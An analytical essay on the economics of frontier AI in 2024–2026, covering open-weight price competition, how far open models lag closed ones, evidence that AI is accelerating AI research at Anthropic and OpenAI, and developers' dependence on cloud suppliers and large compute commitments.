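In May 2024 DeepSeek, a company financed by a Chinese hedge fund, released an open-weight model, V2, and charged 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Larger companies responded within weeks. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model 99.3 percent below the industry's usual level, according to 许. Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its models free.

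Xu describes ByteDance and Baidu as accepting losses on their offers in order to grow. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that V2's price left a small profit. Both accounts can be true, because a price that covers an efficient developer's costs may be below the costs of rivals that match it.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its performance came close to that of OpenAI's o1, at about a thirtieth of the cost according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips. R1 also put pressure on companies that had kept their models closed. Baidu's chief executive had long argued against open release, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models.

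Investors may have reacted too early. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that no one did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but they draw a useful contrast with the summer of 2026, when GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earned most of its money.

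China's Price Law has long banned selling below cost to drive out competitors. The government has also been campaigning against "involution", its term for ruinous price competition, mainly in industries such as electric cars, solar panels and food delivery. In July 2025 two agencies proposed clarifying the Price Law's criteria for identifying below-cost sales. An amended competition law that took effect in October 2025 bars online platforms from making merchants sell below cost.

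These measures were not specific to AI, although the general ban could cover a developer that sold tokens at a loss. Enforcing it would raise prices in China more than elsewhere. A Chinese regulator could tell DeepSeek what to charge, but an American host that had already downloaded DeepSeek's model could keep selling access to it at any price.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was eight points, about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about three months in October 2025, so Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly.

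Open models lag further in some fields. In October 2026 Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a British government institute had found a lag of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). They were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Chinese models as a group, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the gap never fell below four months.

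Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, choose a set of tests for each, and measure how long an open model took to match the era's first closed model. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

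This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figures, because catching up with a fixed target is easier than catching up with the current leader. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores almost seven points higher on Epoch AI's index. The trend is also weak evidence about a fourth era, because it is drawn from only three, whose boundaries the researchers chose in hindsight.

The shorter the lag, the faster a frontier developer must recover its fixed costs. Suppose that a model costs $10 billion to develop and commands a premium only until an open model matches it. To recover that cost in time, the developer must earn $2.5 billion a month above its serving costs if the lag is four months, or about $1.4 billion if it is seven. To keep charging a premium after that, the developer must release a better model, which means paying for development again.

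### Traffic is not the same as spending

Open models handle a large share of AI traffic. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's metered service at the end of March, although OpenAI's traffic had probably grown by August. American businesses also buy directly from China. 许 reports that in June DeepSeek was the fastest-growing software subscription among the companies whose payments Ramp tracks. Its V4 Pro cost about a tenth as much per token as GPT-5.5.

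At such prices a large share of tokens is a small share of money. By Tunguz's count, frontier models had fallen to the mid-40s as a percentage of tokens by early October. If open models supplied all of the remaining 55 percent at a tenth of the price, they would have received

0.55 × 1 / (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 10) = 11 percent

of spending. The true figure would be lower, because some of that 55 percent went to small closed models. But low revenue doesn't mean that open models have little influence on the market. If OpenAI cuts a price to keep a customer from leaving for DeepSeek, the customer benefits and DeepSeek's share doesn't change.

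### Who pays for models that others can sell

An open-weight developer pays to train a model and then lets other companies sell it, so it needs another reason to bear the cost. Amazon has a fairly clear one, because it rents out computing power and designs its own chips, and a good free model gives customers a reason to use both. It also sells Claude through its cloud, so it can earn money whichever model a customer chooses. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge, conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models. DeSantis also said that Ergo's price was not a promotion, and Amazon could keep charging that price even if Ergo never earned back its training cost.

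The French developer Mistral sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies that want to run models on their own machines without depending on the United States or China. It introduced its Large 4 model on October 6 and published the weights on October 29, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Large 4 also gives an idea of what a follower has to spend. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, those roughly 5.8 million chip-hours would cost about $23 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and three more weeks of training before Mistral released the weights, but it is still a tiny fraction of the roughly $6.5 billion that Anthropic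 spent in the first half of 2026 on computing power for purposes other than serving customers.

A model that cheap may not limit Anthropic's prices very much. Mistral itself reports that graders in blind comparisons preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 percent of coding prompts. In Amazon's tests, Large 4 passed 39.4 percent of tasks, while Ergo passed 65.4 percent of the same tasks.

The Chinese developers get their money from different sources. Alibaba, like Amazon, has a cloud business to promote. DeepSeek has money from its hedge fund, while Moonshot and Z.ai rely heavily on investors. Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. A developer with losses like these can keep releasing models only while its shareholders expect it to earn much more later, and they may decide that giving away its best models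 prevents this.

### Whether the releases will continue

Some developers already keep their best models closed. Alibaba built its reputation abroad on open-weight Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026 only as a paid service, according to Epoch AI's records. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open release, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. It later released a version, Muse Spark Open, which passed 28.1 percent of Amazon's coding tasks.

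A developer that is well behind the frontier cannot charge much for its model, so it gives up little revenue by publishing the weights, and it gains attention and users. If it catches up, it would forgo the premium that Anthropic and OpenAI earn by continuing to publish. The developers most able to catch up may therefore have the strongest reason to stop publishing. The best counterexample so far is Moonshot, which released the weights of Kimi K3 even though the model outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests.

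If every developer stopped releasing weights, hosts could keep selling the models they already had, but after a year the best of these would be about 16 months behind the frontier. For comparison, GPT-5.5 came out 17 months after the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and scores 29 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Few businesses would accept GPT-4o as a substitute for GPT-5.5.

But one good open model is enough to limit prices, because many hosts can sell it. Ergo and Large 4 make that limit less dependent on decisions in Beijing and on any American restrictions on Chinese models. They would not fully replace the Chinese releases, since Ergo scores nine points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index.

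### Customers with the hardest work

Amazon's results suggest that the difference in performance between open and closed models depends mostly on how long and difficult the work is. The figures below are percentages of tasks passed. DeepSWE tests programming, and Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific work done by typing commands into a computer.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
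|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| Amazon's coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 7.3 |

Both open models beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, so a customer with that kind of work has no obvious reason to pay Anthropic's price. On very long tasks, Opus succeeds almost three times as often as Ergo. If each Opus attempt also costs ten times as much, Opus becomes the better buy once checking an attempt costs about four times as much as an Ergo attempt. On Amazon's ordinary coding tasks, checking has to cost 29 times as much as an Ergo attempt before Opus is the better buy.

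GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best model in April 2026, and Ergo beat it on all four tests eight months later. A company whose needs had not changed since April could have switched to Ergo without losing quality on similar work. Many companies' needs did change, because newer models could do jobs that GPT-5.5 nearly always failed. This helps explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models still took 69.5 percent of AI spending by Ramp's customers in October. 许 relays a forecast by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, that the market will split, with frontier models going to a few large companies that can afford them and cheaper models doing everyday work.

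Prices had already begun to divide in this way in 2026. In April, DeepSeek offered V4 Flash, a small model, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Between June and late September, the output price of OpenAI's small model, Luna, fell by more than 90 percent, Sol's by two-thirds and Claude Opus's by a fifth. At the top of the market, Anthropic kept Fable's input and output prices at $10 and $50 but cut its cached input price by 75 percent, which Woolf considers a large saving for coding agents. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a direct competitor to Fable at the same input and output prices, but Astra's cached input cost four times as much as Fable's.

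## AI that speeds up AI research, and whether a lead then grows

Open-weight models limit a leader's prices only while they stay within months of the frontier. A developer whose own AI greatly accelerated its research might pull far ahead of both these models and its closed rivals. It could then dominate the market even if customers could switch freely, because nobody else would sell anything comparable. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but little sign that any developer's lead was growing as a result.

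### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra call this mechanism an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with a better internal model than its rivals can write code, run experiments and analyse results faster, so it finishes its next model sooner or builds a better one in the same time. That model then speeds up its research again. Rivals go through the same cycle with weaker models, so each round leaves them further behind. Unlike a data feedback loop, this one needs no customers, so a developer could benefit from a model it never sells.

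According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that "closing the loop" is the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that closing the loop would mean agents building and training models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves later versions of Claude. The warning implies that Anthropic expects its rivals to automate their research too.

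Korinek and Vipra say their argument holds only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. Forethought, a research institute, uses an economic model to weigh this growing difficulty against the speed AI adds to research. Suppose that each doubling of an AI model's capability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. In that case, a leader would slow down as it advanced, while its followers still had easier discoveries to make.

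### How copying changes a lead

Consider a hypothetical leader that is three units of capability ahead of its rival. It advances two units a month and the rival advances one. After six months the leader is

3 + (2 − 1) × 6 = 9

units ahead. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice it can copy features, hire the leader's staff and read published research. Let G be the gap, a the leader's monthly advantage from its own research, and k the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by learning from the leader. Then

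next month's gap = G + a − kG

and the gap narrows if kG is greater than a. Here the rival has to close more than a third of the gap each month. Even then it doesn't catch up completely, because the gap settles at a/k as long as the leader's own research remains faster.

The feedback loop makes the leader's monthly advantage, a, depend on the size of its lead, G. If a = bG, the gap widens when b is greater than k, the fraction of the gap that would otherwise close each month. It closes when b is smaller than k, however large the gap was at the start. A three-unit lead gave the leader an advantage of one unit a month, so b is one-third.

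| Share of the gap closed by learning each month | Gap after six months, fixed speed advantage | Gap after six months, advantage grows with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| 20 percent | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Nobody has measured b or k for frontier AI. Korinek and Vipra describe some of what determines k. Newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Developers shared their research quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but competition has since made them more secretive. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most intelligent tools. The first measure would raise k, and the second would lower b, since a rival that can use the leader's best model gains some of the leader's research speed. Distillation is another way to learn from a leader.

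### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw forecasts for a future model and separate figures for the two main stages of training. These are pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

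METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

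A single jump could account for part of the increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a sudden gain when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A lasting increase in speed might keep widening a lead, but a one-time gain from a larger model would not.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, other improvements alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

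Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much extra research labour such an acceleration would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Capability grows because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each originally contributed one unit of growth a year. To double total growth to four units without faster growth in compute, better methods would have to contribute three.

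Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important, research output is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute)

so tripling output with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easier discoveries faster when they speed up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a gain of 12 times, which is close, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

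Cotra also thinks that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past an early-warning threshold.

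Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment apart from free tokens for the work, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

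Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believed that a description of its progress could help rivals speed up their own, so in terms of the hypothetical race, it did not think k was close to zero.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns tasks with clear answers, and its link to ordinary work is uncertain. The assessment also covers only one company, and doubling Anthropic's speed would widen its lead over OpenAI only if OpenAI's speed had increased by less.

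### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published some comparable information on November 22, when its chief scientist released measurements of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. At 55 percent, the loss falls to 0.60. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

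In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed, for METR, OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast afterwards, by 0.156 a year. At those rates, it fell more in the next nine months than in the previous three years.

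Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of a model's gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models improved greatly in that time, so the flat part of the loss curve understates OpenAI's earlier progress and makes the recent change look more dramatic than it was.

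Broader measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note about this discrepancy that METR published on December 5. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The discrepancy could also come from a measurement error. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

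The loss data also do not show why pretraining improved. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. It could also train larger models on chips it had previously been unable to use well. On this account, OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, and the pace should slow once it has finished. gw treats this as the default explanation until it is disproved, which seems reasonable because the break coincides with the model OpenAI described as the result of two years' research.

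### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly tests one part of research: designing experiments and interpreting their results. It gave AI models eight unpublished research problems like those that frontier developers work on. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the experiments, so a model could not score well merely by writing better code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

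Sherburn compared 20 AI models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts. The score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach a result that took the expert 40 chip-hours in about 17. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

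The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, and continued to double about every 14.6 months with no break in the trend. The newest models therefore needed fewer experiments to reach good results, but were not getting much better at finding results that earlier models could not. This makes the three-month doubling only limited evidence that a leader's advantage will grow, because a developer pulls ahead by making discoveries its rivals have not made.

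TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which matters because a poor initial direction can waste months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and human researchers agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time.

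Other developers can buy access to Opus 5.5 and use its skill at choosing experiments, subject to Anthropic's terms. TasteVal is therefore better evidence of faster research across the field than of an advantage for Anthropic.

### Faster progress for everyone, or a wider gap

Suppose two developers each advance one unit of capability a month, and the follower is six months, or six units, behind. If AI doubles both speeds, a follower that stays six months behind will be 12 units behind, while one that stays six units behind will be only three months behind. The gap in units matters most to a customer choosing a model, and the lag in months determines how long the leader can charge a premium before a rival matches its model.

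Progress has sped up for more than one company. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. If three rivals automated research at about the same time, all would move faster, and none would necessarily gain on the others.

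Rankings are a more direct test of whether leads grow. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third. The table compares that month's ranking with one published two years later in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*.

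| Date | Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2024 | Ratings from users' votes | OpenAI, 1,340 | Google, 1,303 | xAI, 1,290 | Anthropic, 1,286 |
| October 6, 2026 | Practical tasks in fields such as finance and software | Google, 68.9% | Anthropic, 67.0% | OpenAI, 63.1% | Meta, 58.2% |

The table uses two different scales, so it cannot show whether the gaps grew. Anthropic's 2026 entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, belongs to a cheaper family than Opus and Fable, so its position may understate what the company could do. Still, the order of the three strongest developers had changed completely, and OpenAI had not kept its early lead. Raman and colleagues' finding that margins narrowed on a user-rated leaderboard is consistent with this.

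According to an entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that a pseudonymous writer has kept since that year, OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then overtook its rivals and led for some time. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

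This history suggests another explanation for METR's result. If AI had doubled the speed of the frontier on top of the gain from reasoning models, progress should have been four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's speed doubled once. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic was catching up by learning OpenAI's technique rather than starting to build a runaway lead. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because METR's judgment that AI caused most of the later acceleration rests largely on redacted evidence.

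The changes of leader between 2023 and 2025 are a weak test of the feedback loop, because AI contributed much less to research then. The events of 2026 are a better test, and they do not suggest a runaway leader either. METR found that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. Yet in the second half of that year, OpenAI won back business customers with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google took first place in the Vals AI ranking.

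### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings compare only the models that developers have released. Suppose that two developers each advance two units a month and that their newest public models are equally good. The first releases its models one month after finishing them, and the second waits four months. The second developer is then six units ahead internally, but the rankings show a tie. If both speeds double and the release delays stay the same, the hidden gap grows to 12 units. Public rankings therefore become a less reliable guide to who is ahead as the feedback loop from AI to AI research strengthens.

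Including unreleased models noticeably changes the measured trend. Mowshowitz reports that adding more recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that performs better than GPT-6.2, the best model it had released, but Cotra and Denain excluded it from their trend calculation. The lead of internal models over public ones may sometimes be small, however. According to dprkay, two of the internal models in METR's graph share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

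A strong feedback loop would give developers more reason to keep their best models to themselves. Selling a model lets rivals use it, study its answers and learn what is possible. But a developer that holds a model back gives up the revenue from it, and Anthropic needed about $17 billion in the first half of 2026 to break even. It can more easily afford to delay a release by a few months than to stop selling its best models.

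An evaluator would need access to all the leading developers' internal models at the same time to compare their true positions. METR's access covered Anthropic, but even there it had limits, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, presented Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's. The two curves show how each company has progressed, but not which is ahead, because developers divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. If both companies scored their models on the same unpublished text and measured loss per character, outsiders could compare their pretraining directly. They would still have to measure the gains from reinforcement learning separately.

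### How limits on compute slow a leader

A developer that can run thousands of AI systems as researchers still needs chips for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, a leader with four times its rival's research labour and the same number of chips makes progress twice as fast. The rival can match that speed if it has four times as many chips for experiments as the leader. Google has its own chips and advertising profits, so it could make up for weaker AI researchers in this way.

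Limited compute would slow a leader even more if labour were a poor substitute for it. In the extreme case, each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra AI researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use. The TasteVal results suggest that the limit is less rigid, because choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the details.

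AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. A leader as short of capacity as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026 can't put all of its advantage into research without turning away customers whose revenue funds that research.

Over a longer period, revenue can help a leader escape this limit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and better models. In spring 2026, he estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Had those rates continued, Anthropic could soon have bought far more compute than OpenAI. But Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under 50 percent in the third quarter, equivalent to between fourfold and fivefold a year, which is much closer to OpenAI's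 earlier pace. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute had already reached roughly $800 billion.

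## Dependence on cloud companies, and what a downturn would do to the number of rivals

Anthropic buys much of its computing power from companies that also own part of Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. While money is plentiful, such ties give independent developers access to chips they would struggle to finance alone. If investors stopped funding losses, these ties could determine which developers survived and who owned them.

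### Supplier, investor, reseller and competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds and also sell AI products that compete with it. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic's purchase commitments to Amazon and Microsoft, based on a September draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing that Reuters had seen. Rijo gives the Google figure from the November amendment. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the 2025 and 2026 investments.

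| Company | What Anthropic has promised to buy | Investment in Anthropic | Competing interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $110 billion | $8 billion by 2024; $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more tied to milestones | Ergo |
| Google | $121.3 billion | Investor since 2023 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Copilot, and about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025 |

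Cloud companies can buy shares in a developer more cheaply than other investors can. If a cloud company invests $5 billion and the developer spends all of it on the investor's servers, which cost $3 billion to run, the cloud company has given up $3 billion for shares worth $5 billion. A pension fund would have paid the full $5 billion. The discount disappears when the servers are full, because the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to another customer.

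These stakes also change how hard the companies compete. When a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but earns something from the chips it rents to Anthropic and from its shares in the company. Google therefore has less reason than an ordinary rival to withhold computing capacity from Anthropic or to compete with it for customers.

How much control the investors have is disputed. *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a Financial Times article by a former FTC litigator, argues that cloud companies are taking controlling stakes and steering the industry to suit their infrastructure. That description fits Anthropic badly. According to its filing, its "strategic business partners" hold mainly non-voting shares, the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses most of the directors. Any power the cloud companies have over Anthropic comes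 mainly from their supply contracts.

Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of Microsoft and Amazon. Both have since started buying from more suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on further capacity. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys from several suppliers. One of them is SpaceX, which owns the competing developer SpaceXAI. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can cancel, as capefearadvisors found in SpaceX's prospectus.

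### The FTC's report and what regulators did next

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on documents the agency had ordered from the companies a year earlier. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. The staff found that the investors had received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. Some also had the right to be consulted on business decisions, or restricted the developer's freedom to work with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

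The staff worried that other developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, that the partnered developers might find it costly to switch cloud providers, and that the cloud companies would see sensitive technical and business information unavailable to their competitors. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman three days later.

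Regulators have since done little to loosen these ties. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its request that a court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, and asked instead for advance notice of new stakes. Britain's competition authority decided the same month that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the EU's rules for the largest platforms should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

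By late 2026 American regulators were looking closely at chip companies. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that the Justice Department was asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The FTC was reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs, was using them to gain an advantage in data-centre chips. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has described the risk that a dominant cloud company could give its own AI products better prices or earlier access to computing power, which is closer to the risk the FTC's staff studied.

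### The $895 billion of commitments

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur almost half of that before the end of 2030. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) adds that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30. About $213.8 billion is less certain, because Anthropic can end the arrangement or the supplier must first meet a condition, such as finding the money to build.

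In the September draft, Anthropic's spending commitments totaled at least $518 billion. About 80 percent of that was either noncancellable or payable regardless of usage. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote. Gas producers call such terms take-or-pay and have long used them to finance pipelines and wells.

AI contracts include these terms for the same reason. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer needs some assurance that the customer will pay, and so do its lenders. Anthropic's commitments include about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, a chip company that has sought to borrow $60 billion to fund the chips. Without long contracts, suppliers might never build much of this capacity.

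Whether such a contract harms rivals depends on how much new capacity it leads suppliers to build. Suppose suppliers will build 100 units next year and Anthropic would normally take 40, leaving 60 for everybody else. Anthropic instead signs a long contract for 60. If suppliers still build only 100, the others are left with 40. If the contract leads suppliers to build 20 more, the others still get 60. If it leads them to build 30 more, the others get 70 and are better off than they would have been without the contract.

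The harmful case is more likely in the short run because chip factories and power connections take years to build. A new developer would have to buy most of its capacity at high short-notice prices, bidding against Anthropic, which spent $5.0 billion on such capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace this short-term capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure. That could relieve the pressure on other buyers if the new sites open on time.

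### When revenue falls and the payments do not

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and two of them provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, but its payments to suppliers are fixed. A rough calculation shows how dangerous this combination is.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due to suppliers over the following 12 months. If "almost half" of $895.4 billion means $440 billion, payments after those 12 months average about $114 billion a year until the end of 2030. Other cash costs, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, were about $18 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The table assumes that Anthropic starts with $200 billion in cash, raises no more, and cannot cancel or resell any capacity.

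| Yearly revenue | Cash gained or lost in the first year | In each later year | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | +$2 billion | −$42 billion | Past 2030 |
| $68 billion, the third-quarter pace | −$20 billion | −$64 billion | 3.8 years |
| $51 billion, a fall of a quarter | −$37 billion | −$81 billion | 3.0 years |
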